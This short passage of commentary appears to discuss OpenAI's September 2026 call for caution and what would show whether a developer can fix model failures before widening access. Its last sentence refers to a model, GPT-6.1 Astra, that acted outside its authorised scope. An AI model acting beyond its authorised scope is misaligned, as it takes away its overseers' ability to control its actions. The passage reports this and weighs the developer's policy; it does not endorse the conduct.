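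OpenAI has moved some way towards its critics. An essay it published in September 2026 calls for "extreme caution" and says the company will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that broader interventions are also required. The company's next decisions will test its third premise, that a developer can fix a failure before widening access. Publishing the standard for resuming its most advanced training, and keeping to it while a competitor launches something similar, would be good evidence for that premise. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra while it still acted outside its authorised scope would be evidence against it.
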